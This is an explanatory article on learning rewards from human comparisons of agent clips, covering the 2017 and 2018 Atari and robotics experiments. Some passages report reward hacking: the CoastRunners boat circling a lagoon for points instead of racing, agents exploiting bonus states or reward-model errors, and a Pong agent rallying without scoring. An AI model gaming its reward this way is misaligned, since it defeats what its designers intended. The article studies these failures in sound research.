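# Learning rewards from human comparisons of short clips of agent behaviour, and how far the method scales

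## How an agent learns a goal from comparisons of clips

Reward learning from human comparisons trains an artificial agent on a task for which nobody has written a score. A person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The experimenters fit a neural network to several hundred or several thousand such choices, and the agent trains to maximise the network's output. Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) to teach agents Atari games and simulated robot movements without showing them the score.

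### Reinforcement learning and hand-written rewards

The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. The agent is a program that acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulator. At each time step it receives an observation (such as the image on the screen or the angles of a robot's joints) and responds with an action (such as a joystick move or a torque at each joint). The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, it is a neural network. The resulting sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory.

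Ordinarily the environment also returns a number, called the reward, at every step. The agent tries actions, and the training algorithm makes the ones that lead to higher total reward more likely. Later rewards usually count for less. For example, if each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives 100 steps from now is worth about 0.37 now. The agent gets no other description of the task, so the reward has to capture everything the designer wants.

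In an Atari game this is easy, because the game keeps score. Christiano and colleagues give cleaning a table and scrambling an egg as tasks where it is hard. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what function of sensor readings amounts to a clean table. A backflip is a smaller case of the same trouble. Anyone can recognise one, but the researchers behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) needed two hours to write a reward for it, which came out as

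backroll × (1 + 0.3 · height + 0.1 · vel_act + 0.05 · backslide)

where each name stands for a quantity computed from the simulated robot's state and actions. The robot did learn to flip, though by OpenAI's own account much less elegantly than a robot trained on about 900 human comparisons.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a worse failure than a clumsy backflip. It occurred in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race, but their agent found an isolated lagoon where it could collect a high score without finishing the course. DeepMind (2020) uses the same example to explain that rewards for intermediate progress, which designers add to make learning easier, can change which policy is best unless they have a particular mathematical form. Behaviour that scores highly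 on a stated or learned reward but isn't what people wanted is called reward hacking.

Experts make such mistakes too. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, ran eight simple sanity checks on rewards from published research on self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all of them. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, observed experts designing rewards and identified one source of error. The experts judged how good each state and action was on its own, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. A small bonus for a harmless state may look reasonable, but the agent can learn to stay in that state for the rest of the episode to keep collecting it.

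One way round the problem is for an algorithm to copy a person's demonstrations or infer a reward from them. But someone has to be able to perform the task, and few people can control a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. A person could also reward the agent by hand as it acts, but deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score. Comparisons are easier for the person, who only has to recognise the better of two attempts, and the fitted network can then score the experience that nobody watched.

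### The training loop

The method keeps two neural networks. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which takes an observation and an action and outputs a number in place of the missing reward. (In Atari, Christiano and colleagues fed it the last four observations and left the action out.) Three processes run side by side:

1. The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates it to maximise the sum of the reward model's outputs.
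2. A program cuts pairs of clips from those trajectories and sends them to a person, the annotator. In the 2017 experiments a clip lasted one to two seconds.
3. A second training process fits the reward model to all the answers collected so far.

The annotator can choose the left clip, the right clip, a tie, or "can't tell". The program discards pairs marked "can't tell" and stores the rest. At first the policy acts more or less at random, and the annotator picks whichever clip comes closer to the goal. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no earlier clip contained, and new labels on those situations correct the reward model where it had no labels to learn from. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes the design as separating learning the goal from learning the behaviour that achieves it. Learning the behaviour is then an ordinary reinforcement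 learning problem, open to any suitable algorithm, except that the reward changes while the policy trains on it.

Many experiments replace the human annotator with a program called a synthetic oracle. It compares clips using the true reward, which the experimenters hide from the agent, and picks the clip that earned more, or reports a tie if both earned the same. An oracle is instant and free, so researchers can repeat a run many times and vary the number of labels. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used one for most of its experiments. These results are good evidence about how many labels the method needs, but much weaker evidence about whether people can supply them, because people tire and misread scenes, and an oracle works only for tasks that already have a score.

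### From choices to rewards

Let R₁ be the reward model's output summed over every step of the first clip, and R₂ the same sum for the second. The method assumes that the annotator prefers the first clip with probability

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to get scores from paired comparisons. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by exp(R₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)), so only the difference between the sums matters. Equal sums give a probability of one half, and a larger difference moves the probability closer to 0 or 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. Leaving the sums undiscounted amounts to assuming that the annotator does not care when in the clip something good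 happens.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probability to the answers people gave. The measure of misfit is the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

loss = −[μ₁ ln P(first) + μ₂ ln P(second)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ record the annotator's answer. They are 1 and 0 if the annotator chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the annotator chose the second, and one half each for a tie. Training minimizes the sum of this expression over all stored comparisons.

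Suppose the reward model's outputs sum to 2 over the first clip and 1 over the second. The model then predicts that the annotator will choose the first clip with probability e² / (e² + e) ≈ 0.73. The loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 if the annotator chooses the first clip and −ln 0.27 ≈ 1.31 if the annotator chooses the second. The gradient determines how strongly the answer adjusts the two sums, and its size for each sum equals the probability that the model gave to the other answer. This is 0.27 if the annotator chooses the first clip and 0.73 if the annotator chooses the second, so answers that the model already predicts well change the model little.

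The annotator judges whole clips, but the reward model learns a separate reward for each step. This is possible because the same network scores every step of every clip. If the annotator keeps preferring Pong clips in which the ball gets past the opponent, whatever else happens in them, the network best fits those choices by giving that moment a high reward.

People also misclick. The plain formula gives a mistake almost no probability once the sums are far apart, but Christiano and colleagues thought that human raters make some errors at a constant rate, however obvious the answer. They therefore assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random. This changes the probability in the example only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. The effect is much larger when the sums are far apart. If they differ by 10, a wrong click adds about 10 to the loss under the plain formula,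 enough for a single mistake to distort the fit. With the correction, no predicted probability can rise above 0.95, and no single answer can add more than about 3 to the loss.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the reward's offset, a constant added at every step. If 5 is added to the reward at every step, the totals for two 25-step clips both rise by 125, so the difference between them stays the same, and so does every predicted answer. This is mostly harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls such a constant "background" reward, which the agent gets whatever it does. But the constant matters when the length of a task depends on the agent. If an episode ends when the robot falls over, a positive constant encourages the robot to stay up and a negative one encourages it to fall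 quickly. Christiano and colleagues removed endings of this kind from their tasks because the endings revealed part of the goal.

Doubling the rewards in the worked example makes the sums 4 and 2 and raises the predicted probability from 0.73 to 0.88, so the rate at which annotators disagree with the model carries information about the scale of the rewards. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that comparisons determine the reward of every step that can occur, including the offset, given unlimited data, clips of any length, and annotators who err exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Allowing clips of any length permits a comparison between a single step and an empty clip, which reveals that step's reward directly. Real experiments instead use clips of equal length and a few thousand answers.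 If the annotator never errs, as with a synthetic oracle, even unlimited data cannot determine the scale, because doubling all the rewards leaves every ranking unchanged.

Ibarz and colleagues therefore treated the scale of the learned reward as arbitrary. Every 100,000 agent steps, they shifted and rescaled the reward model's output to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. They found this standard deviation by trial, since deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of its rewards.

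Annotators' errors are also useful because they carry information about how much better one outcome is than another. A perfect ranking of three outcomes, A above B above C, does not settle whether a certain B is better than a coin toss between A and C. That depends on how far apart the outcomes are in value, and an annotator who confuses B with C more often than A with B suggests that B is closer to C. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free rankings are not enough to find the best policy when the environment involves chance. By contrast, *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) points out that Bradley-Terry choices between whole trajectories do determine the best policy, provided that the annotator sees everything relevant and there is unlimited data.

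Comparison data run out, and each label carries little information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2023) puts the maximum at one bit per comparison, because there are two possible answers. A tie button raises the maximum slightly. Most labels carry less than the maximum. An answer the model predicts with probability 0.73 carries at most 0.84 bits, and one it predicts with certainty carries none. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person comparing clips supplies only a few hundred bits an hour.

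This makes it worth choosing the pairs carefully. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and sent the annotator the pairs on which these models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation to choosing pairs by the expected value of the information in the answer. Picking pairs for which one model predicts that either clip is equally likely to be preferred is a poor rule, because the model also predicts this when the two clips are equally good, and the annotator's answer is then close to random.

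### Earlier work and the questions of scale

Learning from compared trajectories predates deep reinforcement learning. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used short clips in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). Both clips in a pair began from the same state, which required a simulator that could start from any state. The method assumed that the expert preferred whichever clip was closer to the behaviour of a hidden target policy, which was a simple function of hand-chosen features. A program supplied the expert's answers on four small control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a bicycle upright. Choosing the pairs well could greatly reduce the number of queries needed. On a task of driving an underpowered car out of a valley, 50 chosen queries did as well as more than 500 random ones.

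In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) had the expert rank each new whole trajectory against the best so far. About 15 rankings, again from a simulated expert, were enough for the car problem and for a simulated course of cancer treatment. So few were enough because the learner only had to find one weight for each feature of a trajectory, with the trajectory's value being the weighted sum. Christiano and colleagues describe these features as hand-coded, which is not quite right for *APRIL*, where a clustering algorithm built them from the robot's sensor and motor readings. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) kept the weighted sum and the long demonstrations and added an explicit model of the user's mistakes. They conceded that long demonstrations make ranking errors more likely, but objected that Wilson's short clips require somebody to know in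 advance which starting states are worth looking at.

Christiano and colleagues took clips from the policy's own behaviour, so the two clips in a pair usually began in different situations. They also replaced the weighted features with a neural network that takes raw observations as input. They collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time, because a person can judge a short clip in seconds.

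Three problems could limit this method on larger tasks. First, a neural network fitted to a few thousand answers will be wrong somewhere, and a policy trained to maximise its output may find and exploit the errors. Second, each label takes human time and provides only about one bit of information, so the method may become impractical if the number of labels needed grows quickly as environments become richer. Third, the annotator has to be able to tell which clip is better. This is easy for a backflip, but it may be much harder when the result of a decisive move appears only hours later, or when the agent already plays better than the annotator.

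## The 2017 experiments in Atari games and simulated robotics

Christiano and colleagues tested the method mainly on tasks that already had a score, which they hid from the agent. This let them measure how close the agent came to one trained on the true reward, and whether human comparisons worked as well as those from a synthetic oracle. The tests covered seven Atari games and eight robotics tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The researchers also taught agents three behaviours that had no score.

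### How the experiments ran

The three processes in the training loop ran asynchronously. In Atari, the reward model typically processed one label for every ten steps the agent took. It trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels would not outnumber new ones about the agent's current behaviour.

To cope with the changing reward, the researchers chose policy gradient algorithms, which adjust the policy directly to raise the reward. Earlier work had used these algorithms successfully with changing rewards. The researchers used advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. They kept standard settings for both, except that they adjusted the bonus TRPO gives for randomness in the agent's actions, because an agent that has settled into one way of moving may never try the alternatives that a revised reward favours.

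The reward model was an ensemble of three networks, and the policy trained on the average of their outputs. The outputs had no common scale, so the program normalised each one before averaging. Each network had its own sample of the labels, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. With so few labels, a network can easily memorise the answers. To limit this, the program held out a fraction 1/e (about 37%) of the labels for each network. It then adjusted a penalty on large weights to keep the network's error on the held-out labels between 1.1 and 1.5 times its error on the training labels.

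To find the pairs on which the three networks disagreed most, the program drew ten times as many candidates as the annotator would see. Labels came fastest at the start. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of them compared clips of an untrained policy. In Atari, 500 did, and the reward model made 200 passes over these before the agent began to learn, because an agent that starts on a meaningless reward may pick up a bad policy and never lose it. After that the rate of labelling fell roughly in proportion to

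c / (T + c)

where T is the number of frames so far and c is 2 million for the robots and 5 million for Atari. An Atari run therefore asked for labels half as often after 5 million frames and a tenth as often after 45 million. The schedule was a compromise between having a good reward model early and keeping some labels for situations that the agent would reach later. Human contractors followed it only approximately, since they worked at uneven rates.

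The environments contained clues about the goal, and the researchers removed those they found. In the robotics tasks, a fall now brought a penalty instead of ending the episode, and the agent had to learn about the penalty from comparisons. In Atari, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game ended, so it experienced one continuous episode. They also covered the on-screen score with a black background, because the network could have learned to read it, and hid the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. They dropped the usual penalty for large torques from the robots' true rewards because torques aren't visible in a video.

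### Simulated robots

The robotics tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a four-legged robot called Ant walk. Contractors provided the labels for six of the tasks. They did not know the environments or the algorithm and had read one or two sentences about the goal. One of the researchers labelled the other two tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, because time was short. The researchers did one run per task with 700 human labels and compared it with runs on 350, 700 and 1,400 oracle labels and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward.

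With 700 labels, the agents' average performance nearly matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks, though their training was less stable and varied more. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as useful as oracle labels to equally useful.

With 1,400 oracle labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This is surprising because the oracle's answers contain only information already in the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it guided the agent better on the way to the goal. Movements that usually come just before a high reward tend to appear in the preferred clips, so the reward model assigns them a positive reward too. Matthew Rahtz saw a possible case of this in Pong when he rebuilt the method. In the notes to his published code, he reports that the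 learned reward seemed to rise a little whenever the agent hit the ball, although the game rewards only points and his labels came from an oracle. Christiano and colleagues also mention that small changes in the relative size of rewards and the bonus for random actions could explain the robotics result, but they did not test which explanation was right.

On Ant, training on human labels worked much better than training on the same number of oracle labels. The researchers had asked the contractors to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright and to use speed only as a tie-breaker. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. The human labels therefore reflected good guidance from the researchers, so the result is weak evidence that people judge clips better than a program does.

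The goals in these tasks were also simple. Every true reward was a linear or quadratic function of distances, positions and velocities, and the reward model received the robot's state directly rather than images. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these eight tasks. They used a neural network so that the same design would work for goals without a simple formula.

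### Atari games

The Atari agents learned from images of the screen, and their tasks were harder. Ibarz and colleagues later published approximate scores for the 2017 agents on six of the seven games. The table lists these scores with Christiano and colleagues' description of how each agent compared with one trained on the true reward. All the results in the table are for oracle labels.

| Game | Score with 3,300 labels | Score with 5,500 labels | Compared with training on the true reward |
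|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | Equal or close |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | Equal or close |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Q*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | Close in the end, but slower |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | Never equal |
| Space Invaders | not given | not given | Never equal, though the agent often passed the first level |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | Both had difficulty learning |

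For Breakout, Christiano and colleagues give a score of 20, "or 50 with enough labels". Extra labels made a large difference only in Q*bert, where the score more than doubled, and a smaller difference in Seaquest. Pong scores could barely improve because they were already close to the maximum of 21.

The researchers also trained one agent per game on 5,500 human labels. On most games, these agents did about as well as agents trained on 5,500 oracle labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as agents trained on 3,300 oracle labels. Contractors made mistakes, and different contractors working on the same run applied different standards. They also tended to label in bursts, which concentrated the labels on whatever the agent was doing at the time.

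Q*bert, in which the player hops around a pyramid of cubes to change their colours, was the clear failure. The agent that learned from human labels never cleared the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to evaluate, which isn't a problem for an oracle because it has the score. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues were blunter than the paper, saying the system "failed to work at all" on Q*bert and Breakout.

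In Enduro, by contrast, the agent trained on human comparisons did much better than the agent with access to the true score, and Leike and colleagues call the result superhuman. The player in this racing game has to overtake other cars. An A2C agent that begins with random steering rarely manages this, so it has little reward to learn from. Oracle labels did not help, because they reflect only the score. The human annotators, however, tended to prefer any progress towards passing a car, which gave the agent something to learn from before it first overtook one.

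Christiano and colleagues note that a deep Q-network (DQN), an older algorithm that learns to estimate the value of each action, did about as well on Enduro when trained on the ordinary score as their agent did with human labels. Ibarz and colleagues later combined DQN with oracle labels and scored 1,400 to 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 agents had scored 0. The same change of algorithm reduced the BeamRider score from 10,000 to between 3,000 and 4,000. So the human labels made up for a weakness in how A2C explores, and some of the differences between games in the table are due more to the reinforcement learning algorithm than to the reward model.

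Every result with human labels, for robots and Atari alike, comes from a single run, while the other curves average five runs for the robots and three for Atari. Chance has a large effect on reinforcement learning. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), Rahtz describes running three more copies of a job that had already succeeded, on the toy task of moving a dot to the centre of a square, and only one of the three succeeded. Small gaps between the results with human and oracle labels in the 2017 experiments could therefore be luck. The Enduro gap is probably too large for that, and it has a plausible mechanism. The Q*bert failure is harder to interpret, since one unlucky run could look the same as a real weakness of short clips.

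### Behaviours without a score

The three new behaviours had no true reward to measure, so the researchers described each goal in words, labelled the clips themselves and watched the result. They kept the settings from the earlier experiments.

- Hopper, a one-legged robot, learned to perform one backflip after another and land upright each time. This took 900 comparisons.
- Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot, learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons.
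- In Enduro, an agent learned to drive level with other cars instead of passing them. It had about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of experience. It stayed almost exactly level for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background confused it.

Each robot behaviour took less than an hour of labelling. Rahtz reproduced the Enduro behaviour with his own labels. He avoided the problem with the background by limiting each game to a period when the weather did not change.

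The researchers also wrote a reward for the backflip by hand. Their formula rewards backward rotation, and gives more reward when the robot is high off the ground, puts power into its joints and moves backwards. It has no term for landing. A person comparing two clips can mark down a clumsy landing without having thought of it in advance, which may be one reason the robot that learned from comparisons looked more elegant. Labelling the clips took under an hour, while writing the formula took two. But this comparison covers only one behaviour, and the team that judged the elegance had also built the method and labelled the clips. The time saved was also only human time, since according to OpenAI the robot needed about 70 hours of simulated experience to learn from the comparisons.

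### Which parts of the method mattered

Christiano and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time and trained new agents on oracle labels, 700 for each robot and about 5,500 for each Atari game. Agents did badly when all the labels were collected at the start, and in Pong this sometimes produced an agent that kept rallies going without scoring.

Choosing queries by disagreement was less useful than one would expect, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice in their own Atari experiments, and maintaining several networks slowed updates to the reward model. Rahtz also got better results with random pairs in early tests. He suggests that the networks may disagree most about strange situations, which would leave too few labels for ordinary ones.

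Later evidence is more favourable to choosing queries by disagreement. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of choosing queries on a simulated four-legged robot, with a limit of 2,000 queries. It used PEBBLE, a newer algorithm based on the same method. Agents did better when the program chose pairs by disagreement, or by the uncertainty of a single network, than when it chose at random, even though the uncertain pairs produced more ties. The benefit of choosing by disagreement therefore seems to depend on the task and the algorithm. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) nevertheless describes it as the most common way to choose queries by uncertainty.

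The falling rate of labelling has even less support. With the same total number of labels, Lee and colleagues found no large gain from it over a constant rate in most of their environments. Rahtz also used a constant rate, and left out the ensemble and the 10% allowance for random answers. His agents still learned Pong from oracle labels, and learned to drive level with other cars in Enduro from his own labels. These are easy tasks, so his success does not prove that the omitted parts are useless elsewhere. Wrong answers can do harm, as performance often suffered badly when Lee and colleagues had a simulated annotator reverse 10% of its answers.

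Another experiment replaced comparisons with scores. The oracle reported the total true reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, even though a score carries more information than a choice between two clips. The researchers explain this by the wide variation in the size of rewards in these tasks, which makes the exact number hard to predict, while a comparison only requires the model to get the order right. The Atari experiments avoided this difficulty by reducing each reward to little more than its sign. Scores and comparisons gave quite different results from game to game, but neither was consistently better.

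In these tests, a program supplied perfect scores. The researchers used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them, especially with moving robots. A person who gives one clip a 6 has to remember what a 6 meant when scoring later clips.

### How long a clip should be

In the robotics tasks, the researchers also tried replacing clips with single frames, and estimated that they would need significantly more comparisons to get the same results. They could not run this test in Atari, where the reward model takes several consecutive frames as input. They also found that a longer clip was much more helpful than a shorter one, but much less helpful per frame.

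Both parts of this finding make sense. A longer clip gives something important more time to happen, and in Atari it also gives the annotator context that a single frame lacks, so each answer is more likely to be informative. But an answer carries at most about one bit, however long the clips are. A minute of footage therefore yields at most about 5 bits if it is cut into pairs of six-second clips, and about 30 bits if it is cut into pairs of one-second clips. A longer clip also makes it harder for the reward model to learn which moment decided the answer.

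Simulators produce footage easily, so the amount an annotator conveys per second of work matters more than the amount of footage. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so making the clips shorter saved almost no time. With longer clips, the time per answer grew roughly linearly with clip length. Christiano and colleagues chose the shortest length at which this happened, 1.5 seconds for the robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. The choice rests on early experiments for which the paper gives no detailed figures, and it suits those tasks and annotators. A game that takes longer to understand would need longer clips.

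Later experiments with simulated annotators partly support this result. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) compared clips of 1 to 20 steps. For the same number of comparisons, longer clips improved performance in most of the tests, but the improvement ranged from large to barely visible, and one test showed none.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, studied the trade-off for a fixed amount of footage. Their algorithm trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model, and their judge considers both the reward within a clip and a rough estimate of what will follow. They proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in estimating how good a policy is does not exceed

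(1 / (1 − γ)) · √(L · ln(2/δ) / N) + γ^(L−1) · ν

Here L is the length of a clip in steps, N is the total number of steps the judge sees, γ is the discount factor and ν is the largest mistake the judge makes about what happens after a clip. The first term grows with L because the same footage yields fewer clips, so the average over them is less reliable. The second term shrinks with L because a longer clip pushes the judge's guess further into the future, where it counts for less. The best length lies between the extremes and increases with N. Assmus and colleagues confirmed this on a simulated robot, Half-Cheetah, with clips of 5 to 40 steps and six different amounts of footage.

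Their formula omits the main consideration from 2017, the time a person needs to understand a clip. The 2017 annotators were also told to judge only what they saw, so in principle they were not guessing about the future. Still, very short clips are a poor choice under both analyses, for different reasons.

### How much experience the labels covered

Christiano and colleagues argued that their method reduced the need for human feedback enough to make it practical for the reinforcement learning systems of the time. One version of their abstract says people had to judge about 0.1% of the agent's experience, and another says less than 1%. The figures for the experiments support the second estimate. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, which is 0.55% of a run of 50 million. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips add up to 45 minutes, or about 1% of 70 hours.

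Such percentages can mislead, because they fall whenever an agent trains for longer on the same comparisons. The number of comparisons is a better measure of human effort, and it was small. In Atari, a reward model trained on 5,500 comparisons replaced the game's own rewards over 50 million steps, which is roughly one comparison for every 9,000 steps. Even so, Leike and colleagues wrote that the number of comparisons would have to fall before the method could be used on real-world problems.

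The experiments provide little evidence about how the number of labels needed grows with task difficulty. Seven hundred labels were almost enough for every robot, while 5,500 were not enough for several Atari games. But the Atari agents also had to learn from images, used a different algorithm and faced harder exploration, so the complexity of the goal alone cannot explain the gap. None of the tasks required an annotator to judge a decision whose consequences appeared much later.

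It is also unclear how far the reward models generalised beyond the clips that people labelled. Rahtz noticed that by the time he finished labelling Enduro, his comparisons covered nearly every position the car could take on the track. A reward model could do well there by memorising examples. In a larger environment, where annotators could cover only a small part of the possible situations, it would have to generalise.

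## The 2018 experiments that added demonstrations

An agent that starts by acting at random may never do anything worth comparing. If it stays in one corner of a game, all its clips look alike, and the annotator's answers give no information about the rest of the game. Ibarz and colleagues identified this as one of two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. The other was that comparing clips yields little information per hour of a person's time. They tried to fix both by having a person play the game first.

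Exploration is especially hard in games that rarely award points. When neither clip contains a reward, the oracle reports a tie, which only trains the reward model to give both clips the same total reward. A demonstration shows the agent parts of the game that it would not find by itself. It also provides information faster than comparisons do. It records an expert's action at every step, about 15 times a second, while a comparison takes a person several seconds and yields about one bit.

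### The training protocol

The policy learned through deep Q-learning from demonstrations (DQfD), a version of the DQN algorithm that Hester and colleagues had published shortly before. The network estimates Q(o, a), the total discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a after observation o. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. For every step of a demonstration, DQfD adds an imitation term to the training loss:

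imitation loss = max over a of [Q(o, a) + m(a)] − Q(o, a_E)

Here a_E is the expert's action, and m(a) is 0 for that action and 1 for every other. The loss reaches zero only when the network gives the expert's action a value at least 1 higher than any alternative. The demonstrations stay in the training data, so the agent keeps imitating the expert for the whole run. The program recomputes the reward with the current reward model each time it draws a past step from memory, so old experience does not carry outdated rewards.

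The full protocol had six stages:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone, for 20,000 batches. The reward model has had no training yet and outputs small random numbers, so the policy learns almost entirely by imitation.
2. The policy plays the game. The program cuts 500 pairs of clips from its play, and the annotator compares them.
3. In some experiments, the program adds 1,000 automatic labels. It pairs each of the 1,000 clips from the previous stage with a random clip from the demonstrations and records a preference for the demonstration.
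4. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches. The reward model can now score the demonstrated steps, and DQfD needs those scores to learn how valuable the steps are.
6. The main loop runs for 500 rounds. In each round the policy trains for 100,000 steps on a fixed reward model, the annotator compares randomly chosen clips of the new behaviour, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches on all the labels collected so far.

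The rate of labelling fell over the run, as in 2017. A full run used 6,800 labels, which covered only 340,000 of the agent's 50 million steps. The researchers also tried budgets of 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, reducing the initial batch and the automatic labels in proportion.

The researchers used six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which are hard to explore. For each game, an expert game tester had recorded three to nine episodes, totalling between 12 and 84 minutes of play. The experiments compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone, demonstrations with comparisons, and demonstrations with both comparisons and automatic labels. A synthetic oracle supplied most of the comparisons, and the researchers ran each of these experiments three times.

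### Where demonstrations helped and where they did harm

Demonstrations greatly improved the agent's performance in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels made no difference in Hero. In Q\*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and the smallest label budget than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recorded play, typically a single episode, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of it.

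Comparisons added a lot to imitation too. In every game except Private Eye, agents trained with both demonstrations and comparisons did better than agents that only imitated, and in six of the nine games this held even with the fewest labels. Imitation alone does badly in most Atari games, and the comparisons gave the agent a way to keep improving once it had copied what it could.

In Private Eye, adding comparisons to the demonstrations made performance much worse unless the program also added automatic labels. Points are so rare in this game that most pairs of clips end in a tie. Probably the reward model had learned almost nothing, and training on its output pulled the policy away from the expert's behaviour. The automatic labels gave the reward model a clear difference to learn between the expert's play and the agent's. They also helped in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

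But an automatic label is right only if the demonstration is better. In Breakout, the best strategy is to tunnel through the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce behind it. The expert never did this, and automatic labels hurt the agent's performance. In Enduro, demonstrations hurt performance even without automatic labels. The expert averaged 641 points, while an agent that learned from comparisons alone scored about 1,600, so continued imitation held the agent back. Ibarz and colleagues tried phasing out the imitation term during training. This raised scores in Enduro but lowered them in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert.

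A later theoretical result explains both the benefit and the harm. Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analysed an algorithm that first imitates n demonstrations and then learns from T rounds of comparisons, considering only policies close to the demonstrated one. They measured its regret, which is the total shortfall in score against the best policy over all the rounds. Ignoring constants and minor logarithmic factors, they proved that with high probability the regret is at most

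√T · √(ln(1 + T/n)) + √T / √(n · γ)

where γ is the lowest probability with which the expert visits any of the situations and actions that occur in its play. Both terms shrink towards zero as n grows, because more demonstrations leave fewer policies to search. The proof assumes that the demonstrations come from the best policy, and that a known set of features is enough to score a trajectory. The Enduro and Breakout demonstrations were far from the best possible play, and restricting the search to policies like the expert's would then rule out the better ones.

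Across the nine games, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. To compare games, the researchers rescaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result in any experiment got 1. With demonstrations, automatic labels and 3,400 comparisons, the lowest score among the games was higher than the median score with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations.

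More comparison labels did not reliably raise scores. Without demonstrations, the agent scored about 7,800 on Q\*bert with 3,400 labels and 5,800 with 6,800, and its BeamRider score fell from 4,000 to 3,000. Each experiment had only three runs, so some of this drop may be due to chance. In the four games that depended most on demonstrations, extra labels did improve scores once the agent also had demonstrations, so the benefit of a label depended on whether the agent had already reached the parts of the game that mattered.

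### Comparison with the expert and with the true reward

The table below compares the learned agents with the expert and with DQfD agents trained on the true game score. Both kinds of learned agent had 6,800 oracle labels.

| Game | Expert's average | Comparisons alone | Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | DQfD on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
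| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | not given | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

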